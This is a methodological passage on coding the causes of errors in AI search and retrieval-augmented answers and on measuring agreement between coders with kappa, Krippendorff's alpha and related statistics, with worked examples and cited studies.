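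- The model received the current text and misread it. This would be an interpretation error.
- The model answered from memory and attached the link. This would be a generation error.

Each possible cause would produce the same sentence and the same link. The journalist can record that the answer is out of date and that a cited source has the right information, but cannot tell which cause led to the error.

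The links a product displays are an unreliable record of what the model used. In one answer about an earthquake in Myanmar, Perplexity listed 19 links but referred to only three of them. Coders also cannot assume that a product displays everything the model read.

When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave many precise figures that appeared in neither of its two sources. SRF's journalist could not tell where they came from or whether they were true. Such figures are unsupported, but a coder should not count them as false without checking them elsewhere. This takes time, and some journalists reported spending several hours on one answer.

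The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists 38 ways in which answers go wrong. Most make good symptom codes, such as "out-of-date information", "altered quotes" and "source does not contain or support claim". "Fabricated facts" is harder to apply because it covers statements that appear to be the assistant's invention, and a coder who sees only the links cannot rule out that the model read the statement on a page the product did not display. "Not found in any displayed source" would be a safer label.

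Researchers can narrow the possible causes by choosing their questions carefully. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025) tested eight search tools by giving them excerpts from news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The researchers used only excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. If a tool named the wrong article, they therefore knew that the right one was available on the web. They still did not know whether the tool's own search had found it, especially as some of the publishers block AI companies' software from reading their sites.

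### What a complete trace adds

Missing records are also a problem for developers who can see part of a run. Many agent logs record what each agent wrote but omit what it was given to read. If one agent notes "2024 budget: 3.5 million" and another repeats it, such a log shows which agent wrote it first, but not whether the second agent ever received the first one's note.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* measures how much this matters, using its dataset TraceElephant, which covers 220 failed runs from three agent systems. The record of each run contains the full input and output of every step, plus background such as the task, the agents' instructions, their tools and the system's code. The researchers had GPT-4o identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure, first with the full record and then with parts of it removed. They compared its answers with labels from human experts who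 had read the complete traces.

| What the language model could read | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| No background information | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The model found the correct step 76 per cent more often and the correct agent 22 per cent more often when it had complete traces instead of outputs alone. An agent's role is often clear from its outputs, but finding the exact step requires knowing what information the agent had at the time. Even with complete traces, the model got the step wrong in 70 per cent of cases. Newer models would probably do better.

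These figures are for software. The study did not make the same comparison for people, because its human experts had complete traces throughout. But the researchers also examined an older collection of 184 failed runs that had kept only the outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably assign a cause in at least 21 per cent of them. More training or a better codebook would not have helped with those runs, because the necessary information was missing.

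A team that runs its own pipeline can easily avoid this loss by saving every request to the language model and every reply. The TraceElephant researchers did this with a small program between the agents and the model, without changing the agents. The saved requests give coders the exact context for each answer.

### What to record when the cause is unclear

When the evidence does not settle the cause, the coder should still fill in the symptom column and enter "unclear" as the cause. A note should then list the causes that remain possible and the evidence that would decide between them. Here is how this might look for three cases from the EBU study and one from the road-budget pipeline:

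| Claim | What the coder can see | Symptom | Causes still possible | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francis is the current pope | A cited source has the right information | Out of date | Retrieval, interpretation or generation | The text that the model received |
| A bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford | The cited article dates from 2006 | Out of date | Retrieval or interpretation | Whether the context also held newer articles |
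| Figures for China's exports | Neither cited page contains them | Unsupported, truth not established | No cause code until the figures prove wrong | An independent source for the figures, then the text that the model received |
| The final 2024 road budget was 3.5 million | The context held both years' records | Wrong number | Interpretation or generation | A rerun with the 2023 figure changed |

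Under the codebook's matching rule, the last claim would count as an interpretation error. A team can use that code if it only needs consistent counts and reports that the code describes a match. If the team wants to know whether its model relies on memory, it should enter "unclear" until it has run the test.

For closed products, the coder should also save the exact question, the full answer, the date, the product's name and version, and a same-day copy of every cited page. The coder should record in separate columns whether the claim is true and whether the cited page supports it, because it is often possible to judge both without being able to identify the cause.

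The lack of a visible source for a claim does not show that the model invented it. If coders counted every such claim as a generation error, products that display fewer sources would appear to have more of these errors.

Unclear cases should stay in the published totals. Suppose coders examine 100 wrong claims and find 30 retrieval errors, 20 interpretation errors and 10 generation errors, with 40 unclear. Retrieval's share of all errors could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if none of the unclear claims were retrieval errors, to 70 per cent, if all of them were. Dropping the unclear claims would hide this range and make retrieval appear to account for half of all errors. If the notes rule out retrieval for 25 of the unclear claims, the upper limit falls to 45 per cent.

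## Measuring whether coders agree

Many cause codes depend on judgement, such as whether a claim distorts a sentence in the context or only shares its topic. If another careful person with the same codebook would often choose a different code, the counts depend on the coder as well as the pipeline. Researchers test for this by double coding, in which two or more people code the same claims without seeing each other's codes.

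### How to run double coding

The coders first practise on training items, which they code alone and then discuss with the codebook open. Like the trial outputs, these items don't count towards the result. Once the codebook is frozen, the coders work separately on new claims.

Coders can easily lose their independence without anyone noticing. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, set out three requirements from the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff: complete written instructions, stated criteria for choosing coders, and coders who work independently. Teams often break these requirements by adding rules partway through or letting coders consult each other on hard cases. Long-standing colleagues may also agree because they know what the study is for, while a new team with the same codebook might not agree. Some judgements, such as those made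 when reading a trace, need expertise. Artstein and Poesio accept expert coders for such judgements, but the result then applies only to coders with similar expertise.

Few teams have the resources to code every claim twice. Usually one person codes each claim and a second person codes a sample, called the overlap. If the sample is random, agreement on it estimates agreement on all the claims. The team should draw the sample from the whole coding period, because coders' habits drift, and should not tell coders which claims are in it, since they might take more care over those.

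A random sample of claims for both coders to label may contain very few examples of a rare code. Krippendorff recommends a sample large enough for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. If generation errors make up a quarter of the claims, two coders who each assigned that code at random at the same rate would both assign it to one claim in sixteen, so the sample would need 80 claims. For a code that covers 5 per cent of claims, it would need 2,000.

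A team with fewer claims can use a stratified overlap, which takes a set number of claims from each group, such as each version of the pipeline or each code the first coder assigned. This changes the mix of codes, which affects the usual agreement measures. Ribeiro and Zutshi (2026), in *Self-Reported Health Outcomes in Metabolic Health YouTube Comments*, checked software that looked for reports of better health. They drew their agreement-test sample from comments the software had already classed as positive, so about 90 per cent of the sample was positive, although the software had classed only 4 per cent of all comments that way. A team that stratifies should report agreement for each group or weight the results to match the real proportions.

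The outputs that both coders review should test whether they agree that a claim is wrong, as well as whether they agree on the cause. If coder A marks 70 claims as wrong and coder B marks 68, with 60 in common, comparing causes for only those 60 would leave out the 18 claims that only one coder marked as wrong.

Researchers calculate agreement before adjudication, the step in which the coders settle their differences by discussion or a third person decides. After adjudication, agreement is always perfect, so it can't be used to judge the codebook. Adjudication also corrects only the claims that more than one person coded. The rest still have one person's code, and the agreement measured before adjudication is the best guide to how reliable those codes are. If it is too low, the team should revise the rules, retrain the coders and test them on fresh claims.

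### Percent agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items that received the same code from both coders. Here are the codes that two coders gave to 60 wrong claims:

| | B: retrieval | B: interpretation | B: generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: retrieval** | 18 | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| **A: interpretation** | 4 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| **A: generation** | 0 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| **Total** | 22 | 23 | 15 | 60 |

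The coders agreed on the 18 + 14 + 9 = 41 claims along the diagonal, so percent agreement is 41/60, or 68 per cent.

This figure is hard to interpret on its own because coders who guessed would sometimes agree. If they guessed between two equally likely codes, they would agree on half the claims, and with three codes they would agree on a third. Chance agreement is higher still when one code is very common. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which one category covers 95 per cent of items. Two coders who assigned it at random at that rate would agree on 90.5 per cent of items (0.95² + 0.05²), so observed agreement of 90 per cent would be slightly worse than chance.

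### Cohen's kappa, worked by hand

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance when two coders have each given one code to every item. With *Pₒ* for the observed agreement and *Pₑ* for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is:

κ = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

The top of the fraction is the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A negative kappa means they agreed less often than chance would predict.

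To find *Pₑ*, multiply the two coders' shares for each code and add the results. Both coders used "retrieval" for 22 of the 60 claims, "interpretation" for 23 and "generation" for 15:

*Pₑ* = (22/60)² + (23/60)² + (15/60)² = 0.134 + 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.344

κ = (0.683 − 0.344) / (1 − 0.344) = 0.52

So the coders achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

With only 60 claims, this estimate is imprecise. Its approximate standard error is √(*Pₒ*(1 − *Pₒ*)/*N*) / (1 − *Pₑ*), where *N* is the number of claims. Here, that is 0.060/0.656, or about 0.092. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.34 to 0.70. The formula treats the claims as independent, so the interval should be wider if many of them come from the same few answers.

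Some studies also report that kappa is significantly above zero. This adds little, as Jacob Cohen pointed out when he introduced the measure in 1960, because trained coders should do much better than chance.

#### Finding where the coders disagree

The table of codes is more informative than kappa alone. Of the 19 disagreements, 11 are between interpretation and generation. Merging these two codes into a single "model error" gives a smaller table:

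| | B: retrieval | B: model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: retrieval** | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| **A: model error** | 4 | 34 | 38 |
| **Total** | 22 | 38 | 60 |

Merging interpretation with generation raises agreement to 52/60, or 87 per cent. Chance agreement also rises, to 0.536, but kappa still goes up from 0.52 to 0.71. Kappa would fall to 0.47 if retrieval were merged with interpretation, and to 0.37 if retrieval were merged with generation. The coders can therefore tell a failed search from a model error fairly well, but often disagree about whether the model misread something or made it up. The team should start by rewriting the rule that separates those two codes.

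Merging categories can help diagnose disagreement between coders, but it is a poor way to improve a low agreement score. Artstein and Poesio warn that merging categories after coding is not the same as using fewer categories from the start. Coders who had only two codes to choose from might divide the claims differently. If researchers try several merges and publish the one with the highest kappa, that figure will partly reflect luck.

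### Three or more coders, and missing codes

Fleiss' kappa applies when the same number of coders, usually three or more, code each item. Some coders may agree on a claim while others don't, so the calculation uses pairs of coders. If *n* people code a claim and *nⱼ* of them choose code *j*, the agreement on that claim is:

*Pᵢ* = Σ *nⱼ*(*nⱼ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Suppose three people code five claims:

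| Claim | Retrieval | Interpretation | Generation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total codes | 6 | 6 | 3 | Mean: 0.53 |

Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each category in the 15 pooled codes, or (6/15)² + (6/15)² + (3/15)² = 0.36. The same formula as before gives (0.53 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or 0.27.

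Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, an older measure for two coders. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out that it does not extend Cohen's kappa, despite the shared name. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each coder uses each code, while Fleiss' kappa pools all the codes and ignores who assigned them.

The difference matters when coders have opposite leanings, as when the person who maintains the search tends to blame the model and the person who chose the model tends to blame the search. Under Cohen's method, the agreement expected by chance is lower for such a pair, so they get a higher score for the same observed agreement. Artstein and Poesio see some sense in this, because a verdict they both accept is more credible than one from two like-minded coders. But most studies are meant to measure how reliable the codes would be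 if someone else assigned them, and for that purpose Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling. The choice seldom changes the result much. In one of their examples, one coder used a code for 30 of 100 items and the other for 40, yet Cohen's kappa was 0.348 and Scott's pi was 0.341.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible measure. It starts from disagreement, as Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out:

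α = 1 − *Dₒ*/*Dₑ*

*Dₒ* is the observed disagreement and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected by chance from the pooled codes. To find *Dₑ* for unordered categories such as causes, imagine drawing two of the assigned codes at random without putting the first one back. *Dₑ* is the probability that they differ. In the 60-claim table there are 120 codes, of which 44 are retrieval, 46 interpretation and 30 generation:

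*Dₑ* = 1 − (44×43 + 46×45 + 30×29) / (120×119) = 0.662

*Dₒ* is 19/60, or 0.317, so alpha is 1 − 0.317/0.662 = 0.52, the same as kappa to two decimal places. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two coders with no missing codes, but Artstein and Poesio show that it is a version of Scott's pi with a correction for small samples. In the five-claim example, this correction makes alpha 0.32, compared with 0.27 for Fleiss' kappa.

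Alpha can also give some disagreements more weight than others. This suits severity grades, where coders who choose "minor" and "severe" disagree more than coders who choose "minor" and "moderate". Researchers can weight disagreements about causes too. If they count a disagreement between interpretation and generation as half a disagreement, alpha for the 60 claims rises from 0.52 to 0.60. This rise comes only from the weights, so researchers have to justify them and should choose them before seeing the codes.

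Alpha can be calculated when some coders have skipped some claims, but it excludes claims with only one code because there is nothing to compare. Researchers should not treat "unclear" codes as missing, because that would hide disagreements, such as when coder A enters "unclear" and coder B enters "retrieval".

| Measure | When to use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Always, beside another measure | Ignores chance |
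| Cohen's kappa | Two coders who each gave one code to every claim | Cannot handle missing codes or a third coder |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more coders, with the same number for each claim | Cannot handle missing codes and treats all disagreements as equal |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of coders, missing codes, or ordered grades | Depends on the weights if disagreements are unequal |

*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposes Krippendorff's alpha as the standard measure because it covers all these cases. Alpha is a sensible default for cause codes. When two coders have both coded every item, Cohen's kappa will usually lead to the same conclusion and is easier to check by hand.

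### Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 wrong claims should get the code "source wrong". Both apply it to one claim, and neither applies it to 90. Coder A alone applies it to four, and coder B alone applies it to five. They agree on 91 per cent of the claims, but kappa is only 0.13.

The figure is low because chance agreement is high and the coders barely exceeded it. Coder A said no to 95 claims and coder B to 94, so *Pₑ* is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06, or 0.896.

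Kappa can be low even when coders agree on almost every item, if the code they are applying is rare. Statisticians often call this the kappa paradox or the prevalence problem. It is common because many error codes are rare. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two people tagged the kinds of reasoning that a set of test questions required. For one rare tag, they agreed on 98.99 per cent of questions, but kappa was nearly zero.

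The problem also makes kappas from different questions hard to compare. In the health-comment study, a human coder and GPT-4o agreed on whether a comment reported a positive outcome in 83.7 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.297. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed on whether the software had assigned the right health topic in 81.6 per cent of cases, but kappa was 0.655 because their answers were less concentrated on one option.

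Artstein and Poesio argue that a low kappa is justified in such cases. Reliable coders must be able to tell categories apart, and when nearly everything belongs to one category, two people can agree on most items without looking at them. The test is therefore whether they agree on the rare category. Coder A marked five claims as "source wrong", and coder B agreed on only one of them. Someone compiling a list of records for the town clerk to correct could not rely on these codes, even though the coders agreed on 91 per cent of the claims.

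### Proposed remedies

#### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a measure called AC1, which uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance. For two coders answering a yes-or-no question, chance agreement is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of yes codes. For "source wrong", *q* is 11/200, or 0.055, so chance agreement is 0.104 instead of 0.896. AC1 is (0.91 − 0.104)/(1 − 0.104), or 0.90.

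Gwet argues that kappa greatly overstates chance agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports one of his arguments, that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's estimate of it can approach 1. Kappa bases that estimate on all the codes, although trained coders presumably guess only some of them. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that kappa tends to be low despite high agreement once one of two outcomes covers more than 60 per cent of cases, and recommends AC1 for such data.

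The objection is that AC1 can stay high when coders cannot recognise the rare category at all. Compare the example above with one in which the coders never agree on a yes:

| | One joint yes | No joint yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 1 | 0 |
| Only A says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Only B says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 90 | 91 |
| Percent agreement | 91% | 91% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

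In the second column, the two coders never both chose "source wrong" for the same claim, yet AC1 is still 0.90. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* found the same pattern. When coders agreed on only one of the two answers, kappa was negative and AC1 stayed close to percent agreement.

AC1 also needs its own scale of interpretation, because a study that switches from kappa to AC1 but keeps kappa's labels will appear to have better coders. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for two clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder, and it calls the first "moderate" and the second "substantial" on the same scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* objects to this practice because that scale was made for kappa.

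AC1 is acceptable alongside kappa or alpha. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of hip and knee scans, reports both. AC1 should not replace kappa when the purpose is to count rare errors.

#### Agreement on each category

Another remedy is to calculate agreement separately for each code, as twice the number of claims to which both coders gave the code, divided by the total number of times they used it. For "source wrong" this is 2 × 1/(5 + 6), or 18 per cent, so the coders rarely agreed on when to use it, even though the figure for "not source wrong" is 2 × 90/(95 + 94), or 95 per cent.

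Researchers can also calculate a kappa for each code by comparing it with all the others combined. *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises checking these values because an overall figure can conceal a poor one. For the 60 claims:

| Code | Agreement on the code | Kappa against all other codes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 82% | 0.71 |
| Interpretation | 61% | 0.37 |
| Generation | 60% | 0.47 |

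Per-category agreement figures are unstable for rare codes because they rest on few claims. If both coders had applied "source wrong" to one more claim that neither had given that code, agreement on the code would have risen from 18 to 31 per cent. When a rare code matters to the study, the best remedy is to double-code more claims that might deserve it. The figures are also not corrected for chance agreement, so a common code can look more reliable than it is.

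### Several codes for one error

Ordinary kappa assumes that each coder gives each claim one code. If coder A assigns "retrieval" and "generation" to a claim and coder B assigns only "retrieval", they partly agree, but ordinary kappa would count this as complete disagreement.

The simplest solution is to treat each code as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate kappa for each. This shows which codes are hard to apply. Artstein and Poesio report a study of dialogue in which kappa ranged from 0.76 for marking answers to 0.15 for marking commitments to a future action. But each question is likely to have far more noes than yeses, which brings back the prevalence problem. Some coders also assign more codes than others, as in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, so a study should report the average number of codes per claim for each coder.

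Alternatively, researchers can use alpha with a measure of how far apart two sets of codes are. For the claim above, the coders used two different codes between them and shared one. The Jaccard distance is therefore 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. The Dice distance, which counts shared codes twice, is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. A scale by Rebecca Passonneau also gives 0.33, because one coder's set is contained in the other's.

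The choice of distance measure affects alpha. In an experiment by Artstein and Poesio, 18 people marked which expressions in a dialogue referred to the same thing. Alpha for the same markings was 0.64 with Jaccard, 0.65 with Passonneau's scale and 0.69 with Dice.

The codebook with one main cause and a second column for later faults avoids most of this trouble. Researchers can calculate ordinary kappa or alpha on the main cause and separately report how often the coders agreed that there was a second fault and what it was.

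### Coders who mark different stretches of text

In some studies, coders highlight errors in an answer instead of working from a list of claims. In "the council approved a road budget of 4.2 million in March 2024", one coder might highlight "March 2024" and the other the whole sentence. They may have noticed the same error, but their highlights don't match.

One measure, F1, is twice the number of matching highlights divided by the total number of highlights the two coders made. If coder A makes ten, coder B makes eight and six match, F1 is 12/18, or 0.67. Researchers must decide whether two highlights match only when their boundaries are identical or also when they overlap. F1 does not correct for chance agreement, which matters little when two coders are very unlikely to highlight the same words by accident. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) examines when chance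 agreement is small enough to ignore.

Applying kappa to every word, with "error" and "no error" as the codes, makes the codes very lopsided because most words contain no error. Small differences in where the coders place an error's boundaries can then lower kappa sharply, even when both coders found the same errors.

Krippendorff developed versions of alpha for this task. In one of them, the disagreement between two overlapping highlights is the sum of the squares of the parts that don't overlap. If coder A highlights words 1 to 10 and coder B highlights words 3 to 12, each highlights two words that the other left out, so the disagreement is 2² + 2² = 8. If B highlights nothing there, the disagreement is 10² = 100, so missing an error counts for much more than placing its boundary differently.

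Researchers must state which version of alpha they use. *Argument Mining Driven Analysis of Peer-Reviews* (2020) reports an alpha of 0.861 when only the labels of overlapping passages counted, and 0.568 for the same markings when the length of the overlap counted as well. Artstein and Poesio found a far larger range when people marked the stretch of dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. Alpha was 0.998 when the researchers compared where in the whole dialogue each stretch began or ended, and as low as 0.122 when they compared its distance from the word.

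Coders can avoid these problems when assigning causes by working from the same list of claims. If researchers doubt that people would split an answer into the same claims, they can have two people split a sample of answers separately and report how often the claims match.

### Where the usual thresholds come from

Researchers often describe a kappa with a word such as "moderate" or "substantial". The words come from a 1977 article by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who needed labels for an example in which two neurologists had diagnosed patients with multiple sclerosis. On their scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect", though they admitted that these divisions were "clearly arbitrary".

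Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis sets stricter thresholds. Values above 0.8 count as good reliability, and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow only tentative conclusions. Computational linguists adopted these thresholds in the 1990s. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff had proposed the lower limit very cautiously, and that by 2004 he considered even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong.

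The kappa of 0.52 for the 60 claims is therefore "moderate" for Landis and Koch and too low for Krippendorff. Its interval, 0.34 to 0.70, runs from "fair" to "substantial". No calculation can show which label is right, because nobody derived the limits from the consequences of using codes of a given reliability. Kappa also depends on how common each code is, so the same value can mean different things in different studies.

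*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* rightly notes that how much agreement is enough depends on how people will use the codes. A team that only needs to decide whether to fix its search or its model could act on the merged kappa of 0.71 if retrieval errors clearly outnumbered model errors. The kappa of 0.47 for generation errors is too low for a study whose main finding is that one model invents slightly more than another. Artstein and Poesio found in their own work that only values above 0.8 ensured reasonable quality, but they doubt that one threshold suits every purpose and advise against requiring one for publication.

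### How coders can agree and still be wrong

Agreement measures whether different people get the same result (reliability), not whether that result is true (validity). Suppose a pipeline's log shows the passages that the search found, but not that the reranker later dropped some of them. Two coders see the 2024 road-budget record in the log, assume the model received it, and assign "interpretation error" to every wrong budget figure. They agree perfectly, but the right code is "retrieval error" wherever the reranker dropped the record.

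A crude codebook can also raise agreement without making the codes more accurate, for example if coders must enter "retrieval error" whenever they are unsure. James notes that tight deadlines may inflate agreement too, because hurried coders rely on the same superficial cues. Coders may disagree because a record is ambiguous, not because they were careless, and forcing them to match would hide that ambiguity.

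Coders can also share a bias and agree on the wrong cause. The graduate students agreed in blaming a model's memory for planted dates, but the model had copied those dates from its passages while objecting to them.

Ribeiro and Zutshi treat the agreement between their two language models as their strongest evidence of reliability. The models had a kappa of 0.771 with each other on whether a comment reported a positive outcome, but only 0.297 and 0.332 with the human coder. Both models came from OpenAI and received the same instructions and the same 28 examples, so they may share mistakes. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that they apply the instructions correctly.

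Even when kappa is high, it is worth testing validity with evidence that does not depend on the coders' shared assumptions. Researchers can plant errors with known causes among the claims and check whether coders identify those causes, or rerun some questions with the missing passage added to see whether the errors disappear. They can also ask someone with fuller records, such as the engineer who maintains the reranker, to code a sample without seeing the existing codes.

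### What a study should report

A reader needs enough detail to judge the agreement figure and, ideally, to recalculate it:

- who the coders were, how they trained, and whether they had helped to build the pipeline or write the codebook
- how the team chose the overlap, how many claims and answers it contained, and what share of the total that was
- whether coders worked independently under a frozen codebook, and which records they could see
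- agreement on which claims were wrong, separately from agreement on causes
- percent agreement and a chance-corrected measure by its exact name, with an interval and any weights
- the full table of codes, including "unclear", and agreement on each code
- how the team settled disagreements and what evidence it has that the codes are correct

For the 60 claims, the central part of such a report might read:

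After training on 20 claims, two coders who had not built the pipeline independently coded a random sample of 60 of the 300 wrong claims. Before adjudication, they agreed on the cause of 41 (68 per cent; Cohen's kappa 0.52, approximate 95 per cent interval 0.34 to 0.70). Kappa was 0.71 for retrieval errors, 0.37 for interpretation errors and 0.47 for generation errors. Eleven of the 19 disagreements were between interpretation and generation, so the division between those two causes is tentative.

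## How well coders agree in practice, and why they disagree

In published studies, chance-corrected agreement between coders judging the errors and quality of model outputs ranges from about 0.35 to 0.93. Much of that variation depends on what the coders had to judge. In one large medical study, agreement was nearly perfect on one task and mediocre on another, although both used the same set of answers.

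### Judging each stage separately

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025, since revised) tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 200 medical questions, half of them real questions from patients and half exam-style cases. Each model answered every question once without a search and once with 16 passages from a search, for 800 answers in total. Eighteen medical students and doctors made 80,482 judgements about the passages, citations and answers.

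None of these judgements names the cause of an error. The researchers first drew up a list of 1,924 facts that good answers to the questions must contain. The coders then worked through four narrow questions, and a second coder repeated a random sample of each kind of judgement:

| Stage and question | Coders | Judgements | Repeated | Krippendorff's alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: does this passage support this required fact? | Medical students | 30,784 | 1,280 | 0.757 (0.638–0.852) |
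| Selection: does this citation refer to this passage? | Medical students | 26,032 | 416 | 0.926 (0.906–0.944) |
| Factuality: is this statement in the answer true? | Doctors in specialist training | 15,970 | 972 | 0.512 (0.372–0.636) |
| Completeness: does the answer contain this required fact? | Doctors in specialist training | 7,696 | 328 | 0.742 (0.666–0.812) |

Because the judgements refer to the same facts and passages, the researchers could join them afterwards. For each required fact, they knew whether the search had found support for it, whether the answer cited that support and whether the answer included the fact. They also knew whether the same model had included the fact when it had no passages, which gave them a control. The next table shows the share of required facts that the answers covered, with partly covered facts counting as half:

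| Supporting passage | GPT-4o: without search → with search | Llama: without search → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Found but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not found | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

When the search missed the support for a fact, both models were less likely to include that fact than when they had no passages. The middle row is harder to interpret because a model that leaves out a fact is unlikely to cite a passage for it, so the missing citation may be a result of the omission and not its cause.

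The search was the weakest part of the pipeline. Only 21.8 per cent of the passages it returned were relevant, and for 31 per cent of questions none were. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. Even among the retrieved passages that the models cited, fewer than half were relevant. Adding the search made GPT-4o slightly worse overall, lowering the share of its answers with no false statement from 68 to 62 per cent.

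Coders who judge each stage separately do not have to answer the hardest question, which of several faults to blame for a wrong claim. However, this method does not show what share of wrong claims each cause accounts for. It can show that the search is weak, but not that 40 per cent of wrong claims are retrieval errors.

#### Repairing the weak stages

Kim and colleagues then tested whether their diagnosis was useful by repairing the pipeline. To improve the search, they had the model answer from memory first and used that answer as the query. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained a filter on the students' judgements of 3,200 pairs of questions and passages. On new exam questions, the repaired pipeline was 0.4 to 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the original with all nine models they tried. On published clinical cases, tested with four of the models, it was 4.0 to 5.3 points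 more accurate.

These gains suggest that the students' codes were good enough to guide a repair. But for the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, the repaired pipeline was no better than no search at all. In a check of 27 of the clinical cases, 36 per cent of the passages that Llama cited were still irrelevant. The new kind of query also introduced another type of failure. In one child's case, the model first guessed a parvovirus infection, so the pipeline searched for that and never found the evidence for the right diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

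#### Why factuality had the lowest agreement

For three of the four questions, the coder compares two pieces of text. Selection is the easiest, because a citation and a passage usually share a title or web address. To judge factuality, the doctors also had to use their own knowledge. They marked a statement false if it contradicted the expert answer or established medical knowledge. They also did so if it seemed impossible to verify or implausible, and two doctors can reasonably differ about what is implausible.

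False statements were rare, which probably lowered alpha too. If 93 per cent of the repeated statements were true, for example, an alpha of 0.51 would correspond to agreement on about 94 per cent of all the repeated statements.

This uncertainty matters because some of the findings are small. GPT-4o's fall from 68 to 62 per cent amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and one disputed statement is enough to change the verdict on an answer. The researchers gave all four answers to a question to the same doctor, in random order and without saying which model had written them or whether it had used a search. A strict doctor would then be strict with all four, which makes the difference between the conditions more trustworthy than either percentage alone.

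There is also no agreement figure for the distinction between full and partial support. The coders made this distinction, but the researchers merged the two categories before calculating the alphas for retrieval and completeness because some codes were rare. The completeness measure still depends on the distinction, because the researchers counted an answer as complete only if it fully covered every required fact.

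### Categories that coders understand differently

Coders can disagree because they read a category's name differently. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied why small language models chose a wrong word, or part of a word, over a right one. They calculated how strongly each earlier word pushed the model towards either choice. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas and the model wrote a comma. The calculation showed that the word "commas" in the request had too little influence.

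Two people independently made two judgements about each error. First, they decided whether the calculation explained it, and if so, whether a simple map of the input words was enough or they needed a more detailed graph of the model's layers. Then they classified each explained error by whether the model had given relevant words too little weight, irrelevant words too much, or both. They coded some cases, discussed their differences and coded again:

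| Type of task | Does the calculation explain the error? | Which pattern does it show? |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, before discussion | 71.4% agreement (21 cases) | 38.9% (18 cases) |
| Mathematics, before discussion | 50.0% (16) | 40.0% (5) |
| Writing code, before discussion | 47.4% (19) | 58.3% (12) |
| Writing code, after discussion | 88.2% (34) | 83.3% (24) |

Coders chose among three codes for each judgement, and before the discussion their agreement was in some cases hardly better than chance. The category "too little weight" has no obvious threshold, so each coder had to choose one.

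The discussion clearly helped with the first judgement, where the 95 per cent intervals before and after it do not overlap. The intervals for the second judgement overlap, so the size of that improvement is uncertain. The 19 cases coded before the discussion and the 34 coded after it add up to the number of usable cases from that test, which suggests that the later cases were new to the coders. If so, the discussion taught them a rule they could apply to new cases.

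The later figures cover only the coding tasks, although the main results for all the tasks use the codes assigned after discussion. These errors were also unusually clear-cut, because Tan and colleagues excluded between 59 and 83 per cent of failures, depending on the test. They most often excluded a failure because they could find no replacement for the wrong word that corrected the answer. In other cases they could not identify the first wrong word, or the model never stopped writing. Two coders would probably find it harder to agree on the excluded cases.

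Unclear categories are the easiest source of disagreement to fix, because the team can write the missing threshold into the codebook after a trial.

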